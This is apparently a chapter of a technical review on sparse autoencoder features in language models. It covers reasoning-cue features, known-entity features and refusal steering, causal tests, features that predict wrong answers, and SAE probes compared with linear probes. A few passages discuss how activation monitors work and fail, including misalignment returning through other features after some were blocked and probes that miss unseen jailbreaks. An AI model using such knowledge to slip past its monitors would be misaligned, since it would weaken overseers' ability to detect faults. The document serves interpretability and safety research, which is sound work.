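It classified none of the 248 features tested in the main experiments as genuine, and it rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the other configurations passed either. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on the "I" in "First, I need to", including in a passage about finding a suitcase at an airport. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", and was active on instructions for packing china.

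Some of the published counterexamples are less convincing. In one, a person works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed content as well as wording. One original passage plans, step by step, how to answer a question about AI ethics, while its paraphrase states where the ethical risks are greatest. A feature for planning should be active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase.

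### Why a sparsity penalty favours a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. They split an activation on reasoning text into a cue that is always the same, such as the trace of the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content and phrasing:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue lies along one direction, $v_1$, with size $a$. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. These directions are all at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has exactly one entry for each, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

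With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute feature values, the best code moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any value smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. This reduces one large value only slightly, but it can remove many small values almost entirely.

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the code subtracts 0.2 from each value, so the cue falls from 1 to 0.8. If the varying part covers 100 directions, the typical value along each is 0.1, and on average about 95 of the 100 become zero. The table shows how much of the varying part's squared length remains, computed with the exact formula from the proof.

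| Directions sharing the varying part | Typical value along each | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

The cue keeps 64% of its squared length in every row, although both parts started out equally large. The theorem's simpler upper bound is 5.4% for 100 directions and shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries.

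The theorem doesn't establish that reasoning is the part that varies. If a language model represented backtracking along one stable direction, the theorem would preserve that direction as well as it preserves "wait". A trained dictionary can also learn entries for combinations that occur often, while the random vector $g$ has no such combinations. Ma and colleagues present the theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that.

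### Could any single feature pass?

If reasoning is spread over many directions, no single feature should meet the three conditions, so a score of zero out of 248 would be expected before running the test. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features, or that some features may respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Their results are evidence against calling one feature "the backtracking feature", but they don't rule out that a group of features could represent backtracking.

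Even features for simple concepts miss some relevant texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counted how many also activated it. Among 1,347 features in Gemma-2-2B with clear meanings, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, so bad test texts don't explain most of the misses.

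The search for counterexamples is also strict, because it tests whether failures exist rather than how common they are. Suppose a feature stays active on 90% of paraphrases. Over ten rounds, Gemini would write 50 paraphrases and have an 89% chance of finding at least three failures, so a fairly reliable feature would usually fail.

However, most features failed much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% needed only one or two. A feature that is 90% reliable would have a 7% chance of producing at least three failures among the first ten paraphrases. This comparison is rough because Gemini's paraphrases were meant to produce failures and are not a random sample, but it suggests that many of these features depend heavily on wording. The speed of the failures and the trivial texts that activated some features are better evidence than the zero, because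 the conditions are too strict for the zero alone to support a conclusion.

Ma and colleagues did not run the same procedure on features for plain concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as a control. If those features failed as quickly, the procedure would be rejecting SAE features in general.

### What activates a feature and what the feature changes

Token injection is a causal experiment in which researchers insert tokens and measure how the feature responds. In causal mediation, researchers change the feature itself, so the two methods can give different answers.

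| Experiment | What changes | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token injection and counterexamples | The text | The feature's value |
| Ablation and patching | The feature's value | The model's output |
| Steering | The feature's direction, often beyond its natural range | The model's output |

Suppose feature W is active only on the word "wait", and later layers respond to it by making the model recheck its last step. Token injection would correctly classify W as token-driven, but W would also be part of the mechanism, because ablating it would stop the model from rechecking. A feature could also respond perfectly to reasoning in any wording and have no effect on the output, like feature B in the toy model.

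Some evidence suggests that reasoning words affect a model's accuracy. When Galichin and colleagues prevented the model from writing any of their ten reasoning words, its accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words instead gave an average of 48.6%. The effect on MATH-500 was smaller. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6%, compared with 89.4% for random words. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so "wait" may affect the steps that follow it, and a feature that detects the word could mediate that effect.

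Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study on the top three s1K features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. AIME accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes minimal, but one is a fall of 24 points. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. The researchers do not regard steering as a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning.

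This does not contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found, because the two teams steered different models with differently chosen features. Ma and colleagues used the other team's SAE for their injection tests, but they selected features from it by Cohen's $d$ and did not specifically test the 46. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms. The steering results support the weaker claim that amplifying some of these features can change how the model reasons.

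In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring ordinary effects. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE with one dictionary shared by two models, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They used attribution at the token just before "wait" to estimate how much zeroing each of 32,768 features would change that word's probability. They then steered with the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

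Many features in the first group just made the model repeat "wait". Those in the second group had more varied effects, such as making it start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. The researchers also steered with four features on 100 problems from MATH-500. All four made the answers at least 21% longer, but accuracy did not consistently improve. It was 81% without steering, 84%, 81% and 79% with three features from the second group, and 61% with one from the first.

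Attribution to "wait" still measures a feature's effect on a word, not on the reasoning that follows. An experiment that none of these studies ran could test whether a feature carries the word's effect on the reasoning. Researchers would take a passage in which "Wait" leads the model to find a mistake, replace the word with a neutral one, and patch in only the feature's value from the original run. If the model found the mistake again, the feature would be part of how it corrects itself, even if only the word "wait" ever activated it.

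## Features that mark known and unknown entities

A language model asked about an obscure film may make up an answer or say that it doesn't know the film. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found two SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't. Steering with one of them made the model decline to answer. Che and Li then copied the features' ordinary values from one prompt into another, a kind of test that the reasoning studies lacked, and the model's behaviour barely changed.

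### Selecting the features and steering with them

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about each, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded the SAE features at the last token of each name and scored every feature $j$ by

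$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed.

This is contrastive selection with a safeguard against features tied to one type of entity. The method scores each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, then ranks features by their lowest score, so a feature that detected only obscure songs would rank low. It also excludes any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile. The top-ranked unknown-entity feature, in layer 15, is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". The top-ranked known-entity feature, in layer 13, is active on the real names.

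The researchers found these features in the base model but steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. A strength between 400 and 550 made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. With the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one example it led the model to make up an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

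Ferrando and colleagues also changed the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined to answer much less often. This is their best evidence that the model needs the direction, although they compared it with ten random features only for steering, not for this weight change. They suggest that the feature interferes with factual recall, because steering with it reduced fact-retrieving heads' attention to the name. That result also comes from strong steering, so it may not reflect what the feature does at its usual values.

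### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims that researchers make about features and assign a test to each.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks the concept | It separates the two conditions on new inputs |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with a check of the value the feature reaches |
| Sufficiency | The feature's ordinary value is enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
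| Use | The model's behaviour depends on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. Steering can push a feature far outside this range, so it can support a claim of control without supporting claims of sufficiency or use. Che and Li test sufficiency and use only with values observed on real prompts.

Let $u$ stand for a set of questions about unknown entities and $k$ for matched questions about known ones, and let $z_u$ and $z_k$ be the feature's values on them. Write $D(q, z)$ for the share of questions in set $q$ that the model declines when the feature takes the values $z$. The difference to explain is

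$$\Delta = D(u, z_u) - D(k, z_k)$$

**Installation** gives each known-entity question the value from its unknown-entity match, and **removal** does the reverse. These are the two tests from the pronoun study, now expressed as shares of the natural difference. For installation the share is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{D(k, z_u) - D(k, z_k)}{\Delta}$$

and for removal it is

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{D(u, z_u) - D(u, z_k)}{\Delta}$$

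If the model declines 30% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones, and installation raises the rate for known entities to 45%, then $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 0.5.

**Downstream rescue** starts with an edit in an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the unknown-entity questions. The researchers leave this edit in place, set the feature back to its original value in its own layer, and measure how much of the lost behaviour returns:

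$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{edited}}}{D(u, z_u) - D_{\text{edited}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{edited}}$ is the share of questions the model declines with the upstream edit alone, and $D_{\text{restored}}$ is the share it declines after restoration. Che and Li measure the strength of sufficiency by $\rho_{\text{install}}$ and the strength of use by the larger of $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ and $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$.

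### Redundancy and joint need

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that installing and removing the same component can give opposite results. The following numerical example adds rescue to the comparison. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on questions about unknown entities and both 0 on questions about known ones, and the model declines to answer when the output is 1. The table shows tests of A alone. In the rescue test, the upstream edit sets both components to 0, and the researchers then restore A.

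| How the output depends on A and B | Output after installing A | Output after removing A | $\rho_{\text{install}}$ | $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ | $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\max(A, B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed: $\min(A, B)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They add up: $(A + B)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either component A or B is enough on its own, removal misses A's contribution because B remains. When both are needed, rescue misses it because B is still off. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the two measurements.

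The rescue and installation results are equal in every row because this upstream edit turns the unknown-entity run into a copy of the known-entity run. In a real model the edit usually changes less, so the two results can differ. But the more the edit changes, the more rescue becomes a second test of sufficiency, even though it counts as evidence of use.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to sort the connections in a circuit, searching once by removal and once by installation. Connections found only by removal belong to a group whose members are all needed, those found only by installation are redundant, and those found by both have effects that add up. In the models studied, redundant connections typically linked backup paths for the same function. Most circuit searches work by removal, so they tend to miss some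 of these paths. According to the paper's analysis, a removal search that relies on gradient estimates misses them all.

### The entity features at ordinary values

Che and Li first reproduced the published evidence. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature had an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 400 raised the share the model declined from 33.0% to 79.0%, a rise of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5).

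A language model judged whether each response declined the question, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. It counted a hedged response as an answer if the response still supplied one. The original study instead searched for phrases typical of declining, and that method would count 92.3% of the same steered responses as declining.

Next they set the unknown-entity feature to fixed values at the last token of the name in 400 new questions about unknown entities. One value was near the 95th percentile of the feature's ordinary values, and the other was the value that the published steering produces.

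| Setting | Feature's value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| High but natural | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural value changed the rate by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The steering value raised the rate by 12.0 points, but that value is almost four times the highest the feature reached on any unedited question.

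Che and Li suggest that such a large edit could work through computations that the feature's ordinary variation never engages. A small effect per unit, added up over a large edit, could also explain the results. Raising the feature from its median to 15.5 moves it about a tenth as far as raising it to 117.8, so a proportional effect would be about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 they measured. Under either explanation, the feature's ordinary variation explains little of when the model declines.

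The steering value also had a much smaller effect here than the published steering did, 12 points compared with 46, probably because the published method also edits the tokens after the name. The experiment didn't set the feature to natural values at those later tokens, so it doesn't show whether the feature matters there.

Installation and removal are more direct tests because they use the difference between known and unknown entities. Che and Li matched 148 pairs of questions of the same type, such as two about who directed a film. The model declined to answer 30.4% of the questions about known entities and 58.1% of those about unknown ones. For the known-entity feature, installation means lowering the feature's value on a known name to its value on an unknown name.

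| Feature | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

All of these intervals include zero, and they are wide because a share of 0.12 corresponds to only five more declined questions out of 148. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an unknown-entity feature that accounts for a third of the difference. Che and Li didn't run downstream rescue for either feature, so the features' strength of use could be higher than the removal figures.

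Low scores on both tests rule out simple versions of redundancy and joint need, since in either case a component would score 1 on one of the tests. Features could still act together in larger groups. Suppose the model declines to answer when at least two of three features are on. Installing one feature doesn't reach the threshold, and removing one leaves the other two on, so every feature scores 0 on both tests even though the three together determine the behaviour. An SAE that splits unfamiliarity across several features could produce this result.

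The weight edit in the original study is also consistent with the low removal figure. It blocked the direction in every layer and at every token, including any contribution to it from other features, while Che and Li changed one feature's value at one token.

Another experiment tested whether the known-entity feature helps the model answer correctly. It used 500 pairs of names for the same entity, one common and one rare, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a game. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name (7.6 to 14.8). Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0), but copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). This is a demanding test for a feature that is supposed to mark recognition, because the whole activation also carries information about which entity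 the question is about, which a familiarity signal can't supply.

### Directions that carry more of the difference

The failure could be specific to these two SAE features, or the model might not represent familiarity at this point at all. To distinguish these explanations, Che and Li tested difference-of-means directions between unknown and known entities. They fitted one direction in Gemma 2 2B and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in layer 15 at the last token of the name. They then copied each activation's position along the direction from one question in a matched pair to the other, using the same 148 pairs for Gemma and 400 pairs for Llama.

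| Direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates most of the difference between known and unknown entities. The information is therefore present at this token and affects whether the model declines, but the single SAE feature captures little of it. The direction seems to be needed together with something else, since it can't produce the behaviour alone.

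Llama has the opposite pattern. Installing the direction's value makes the model decline questions about known entities almost as often as unknown ones, while removing it has hardly any effect. This looks like redundancy, because by layer 15 attention may already have copied the information to later tokens, which an edit at the name doesn't change. Later layers may also compensate, as they do in factual recall when attention layers are removed.

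But pure redundancy would also produce a high rescue score. In Llama, the upstream edit lowered declined questions from 299 to 249 out of 400, and restoring the direction brought back only 13 of the lost 50. The edit must have disrupted something else that the direction can't replace, so the two-component example fits Llama only roughly. Each result also comes from a single layer and token, and a different site could give a different pattern.

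A positive control shows that the method can detect effects within the natural range. Che and Li fitted a direction to prompts that tell the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29.0 points (18 to 39) on 100 held-out prompts.

### The agreement features, retested

The best results came from the features for subject–verb agreement that Marks and colleagues found by attribution and labelled by hand in Pythia-70M. Che and Li treated 147 of these features, from the residual stream of all six layers, as one set. The published test sentences reuse nouns from the sentences used to find the features, so Che and Li wrote new ones with 58 groups of nouns, which gave 232 pairs. They measured the behaviour as the score of the singular verb minus the score of the plural verb. This measure differs by 7.32 between singular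 and plural subjects.

The experiments used two methods to write the feature values into the model. The **decoder update** adds the requested change along each feature's decoder direction, which is the standard way to edit an SAE feature. Because these directions overlap, re-encoding the edited activation gives values somewhat different from those requested. The **encoder-constrained update** searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder return the requested values almost exactly.

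| Update | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.946 (0.915 to 0.972) | 0.951 (0.910 to 0.981) | 0.877 (0.807 to 0.927) |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.799 (0.773 to 0.825) | 0.981 (0.941 to 1.015) | 0.560 (0.47 to 0.65) |

The update that matches the feature values more closely reproduces the behaviour less well. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce the intended feature values and still leave the wrong activation. Both updates made the model prefer the intended verb in at least 98% of pairs, so the difference is in how strongly it preferred the verb, which a count of right and wrong verbs would not have shown.

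An edit along the unknown-entity direction raises the encoder's value for that feature by only 28% of the amount added, so Che and Li made the edit about 3.5 times as large to reach the requested value. The standard formula would have made a smaller edit, so their update rule is unlikely to explain why the feature had so little effect.

The agreement features also had an easier test. All 147 were edited together, across every layer, while the entity features were edited one at a time. The prompts were only two tokens long, like "The nurse", so the edited token was both the subject and the place where the model predicts the verb. In the last layer, the features' output feeds almost directly into the verb scores. Editing random sets of 147 features with similar activation rates shifted the score difference by only 0.28 to 0.65, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the result. A closer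 comparison would install a large group of entity features in every layer, at the name and the tokens after it.

Even an edit that uses natural values doesn't produce a natural activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for almost any choice of weights and steering vector, no prompt could produce exactly the steered activation. The theorem applies to small and large edits alike and doesn't measure how far the steered activation is from the nearest natural one. This is a reason to report the size of an edit, as Che and Li do, but not to distrust all edits equally.

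### Detection without control

Some features and directions detect unknown entities but can't be used to steer the model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000). Yet adding the difference-of-means direction between them made the model decline to answer less often. An SAE feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined.

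In the same model, installing the value of Che and Li's direction had the expected effect of making the model decline more. They measured the direction at the name and used only natural values, whereas Galeone and colleagues measured theirs at the last token of the prompt and chose the steering strength themselves. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

Galeone and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. They built a detection direction by subtracting the model's output vectors for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". They built a control direction in the same way from words typical of declining and words typical of answering. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12. Identical directions would give 1, and unrelated ones about ±0.02. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine ranged from 0.12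 to 0.20, and they interpret this small but consistent value as a signature of the gap.

The word lists may explain most of the similarity between the two directions. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", but "It" appears with opposite signs. If all the word vectors had equal length and were otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of $0.05/\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}$, or 0.11. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the two directions have almost nothing in common beyond the shared words. This supports the claim that detection and control are separate here, but it also makes the consistency across models less informative.

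Galeone and colleagues' own results show that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction also fails to predict which behaviours a researcher can steer. In their contrasting case, output format, the model wraps JSON, a common data format, in formatting marks, and one direction both detects this habit and stops it. But a separate detection direction for format, which they built from activations, was also almost at right angles to the direction that controls the format. The cosine is weak evidence because many different directions can detect the same property. Most of their experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition, and the detailed analysis covers only invented entities.

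The models in these studies are small. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for an entity feature in one of them, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814 (0.731 to 0.898), about as well as a linear probe, but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to decline. Ablating 200 features had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but when Vicentino checked the answers, the ablation had made the model invent more. The share of wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right ones fell from 8% to zero. The larger effect is therefore not evidence of a mechanism for declining. It is also unclear how many of these entities the model knew, since only 8% of its answers were right before the ablation.

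## Features that predict wrong answers

The entity features distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but their ordinary values had little effect on whether the model declined to answer. This makes them a poor explanation of the model's behaviour, but it may not matter if the goal is only to predict wrong answers. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both uses. They looked for SAE features linked to wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, suppressed them to see their effects, and used three of them to decide which questions Llama should answer.

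### Separating mistakes from uncertainty

Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a ranking of features by their activity on wrong answers will also pick up features that track uncertainty. To separate the two, Patel and colleagues used MMLU's multiple-choice questions, half of them to find features and the other 7,021 to test the results. For each question they recorded whether the model's likeliest answer was right, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the four options:

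$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and about 1.39 if all four are equally likely. The researchers counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

Group A contains confident right answers. The answers in C are also right but less confident, and those in B are also confident but wrong. Features significantly more active in C than in A, but not in B than in A, are "pure uncertainty" features. Those significantly more active in B than in A, but not in C than in A, are "pure incorrectness" features, and those significantly more active in both B and C than in A are "confounded". The selection does not use group D. Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features,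 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded ones. Gemma had 7,766, 3,778 and 934 respectively.

The label "pure" means only that one of the two tests was not significant, which can happen even if the feature is related to both properties. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label and most of the others became confounded, while 90.2% of the confounded features stayed confounded. The researchers also tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features unrelated to correctness, about 250 would pass in the expected direction by chance, so some of the 255 may be unrelated to mistakes.

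### Suppressing each group

To test what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero one at a time at the last token, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this for up to five features per layer from each group.

Of the 137 pure incorrectness features tested in Llama, 68% produced almost no change in accuracy. The average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions in 7,000. In Gemma, the average change was −0.01 points, but only 42% of the 195 features left accuracy unchanged. Testing features one at a time could miss an effect that several of them share, as the examples of redundancy showed. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the features may matter in other tasks or under other interventions.

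Suppressing one pure uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.21 points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.70 points. The paper calls pure uncertainty features essential, but 63 of the 160 tested in Llama passed a screen for harmless features, and suppressing all 63 together hardly changed accuracy. A fairly simple explanation for the damage from the others is that entropy is computed from the model's output alone, whereas correctness also depends on an answer key the model doesn't have. Late features that help choose between the four options will therefore often differ between confident and uncertain answers, and removing them disrupts the choice.

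For the confounded group, the researchers suppressed features one at a time and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. This left 55 features in Llama and 39 in Gemma. They then suppressed each model's remaining features together on the held-out questions. The random features in the table had to pass the same screen.

| | Llama, accuracy | Llama, entropy | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, entropy |
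|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random features | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded features | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama answered about 77 more questions correctly. Gemma answered about 14 more, a gain that could easily be noise. Llama's features also raised its accuracy by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 0.70 points on RACE, a reading test, without being selected again for either test.

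Only the confounded features that passed the screen harm the model's output, though Patel and colleagues conclude that confounded features in general do. When they selected features by the fall in entropy alone, 86 of the 102 qualified, and suppressing those lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.78 points.

The fall in entropy is not clearly an improvement either, because suppression made Llama far more confident but only slightly more accurate. A distribution with entropy $H$ gives its most likely option a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so an average entropy of 0.205 means that Llama gave its chosen answers a probability of at least 81% on average, but it was right 63% of the time.

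### Three features as a warning

Patel and colleagues next trained classifiers to predict from the features in each layer whether the model's answer would be right. A classifier using three confounded features from Llama's layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.787. Classifiers using pure incorrectness features stayed near chance, even though significant differences defined those features. With 1,000 answers in each group, a Cohen's $d$ of 0.1 is significant at the 5% level, but a random wrong answer would have a higher value than a random right answer only about 53% of the time.

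A classifier like this lets the model skip questions it will probably get wrong. The table shows the results when the model answers only if the predicted chance of being right is high enough.

| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| At least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| At least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| At least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| At least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |
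| Model may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier withholds 3,312 answers, of which about 1,980 are wrong and 1,330 right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. The paper also compares the classifier with the model's own use of "I don't know". The fair comparison is at a threshold of 0.3, where both methods answer a similar share of questions and the classifier's advantage is about two points.

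Output entropy predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.805, slightly better than the three features, and it requires no SAE. The features have the practical advantage of being available a little over halfway through the model, before it has computed an answer.

### What a monitor needs

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a score $a$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and let $y$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its quality depends on two rates:

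$$\text{detection rate} = P(a > t \mid y = 1), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = P(a > t \mid y = 0)$$

Neither rate involves changing $a$, so the feature behind the score may cause mistakes, result from them, or share a cause with them. For instance, a feature that is active on questions about obscure tax law could predict wrong answers well if the model lacks the relevant facts. Setting the feature to zero wouldn't supply those facts, so suppressing it would appear to have no effect, even though the feature would still be useful for predicting mistakes.

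The two rates do have to remain the same once the monitor is in use, and even then the meaning of an alarm depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs are bad, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,P(a > t \mid y = 1)}{\pi\,P(a > t \mid y = 1) + (1 - \pi)\,P(a > t \mid y = 0)}$$

If a detector flags 90% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones, about 91% of its alarms are correct when one output in ten is bad, but only about 8% are correct when one in a thousand is bad.

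A mediator would have an advantage as a monitor if a behaviour could occur only through it, because the behaviour could then never occur while the mediator was off. But few features are necessary in this sense. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the features that steer towards misalignment, longer training brought misalignment back through other features. A feature that contributes to a behaviour can also be a poor detector of it, if the feature is often active when the behaviour doesn't occur.

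### SAE features against simple probes

If features only need to be associated with wrong answers, SAE features should be compared with other ways of reading activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the features whose mean activations differed most between the two labels, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear probe to those. The alternatives included an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation and a small neural network.

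They asked whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and scored it on separate test data. An SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one label was rare, and they did no better than linear probes when some training labels were deliberately made wrong.

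Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using each feature's largest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the ordinary probes used only the last token. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the ordinary probes a way to draw on the whole text, and the figure fell to 8.7%.

SAE features did better at exposing errors in the data. One feature that seems to detect ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of the 1,000 CoLA sentences checked. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels did, probably because choosing one existing feature leaves little room to fit the errors. A linear probe could also have revealed the problem, but SAE features come with descriptions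 that make the search easier.

Studies from 2026 haven't reversed the result. In Vicentino's test on known and unknown entities, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.887, not significantly better than the best SAE feature. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for features that track correctness in GPT-2 and, unlike Patel and colleagues, corrected for the number of tests. Of 24,576 features, 307 remained significant. The best explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, compared with more than 35% for linear probes, although the SAE came from layer 6 and probes worked best in layer 11. A linear probe can combine many weak signals, so this gap is stronger evidence about single features than about the whole dictionary.

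SAE dictionaries may also be incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A linear probe is still the sensible first choice for a property that researchers can label, while SAE features are more useful when nobody yet knows what to look for.

### When the inputs or the model change

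Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on inputs unlike their training data. In eight tasks they used translated prompts, altered names or harder examples, and SAE probes often generalized worse than linear ones. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it isn't active on the French phrase. The feature is therefore narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms". Using another model to discard features that looked irrelevant raised the SAE probe's AUC on the French text by only 0.024, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

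Other associations come from accidents in the data. A punctuation feature separated human text from AI text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often with a space. A monitor built on this feature would fail on text with the trailing spaces removed.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a problem closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training data didn't contain. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

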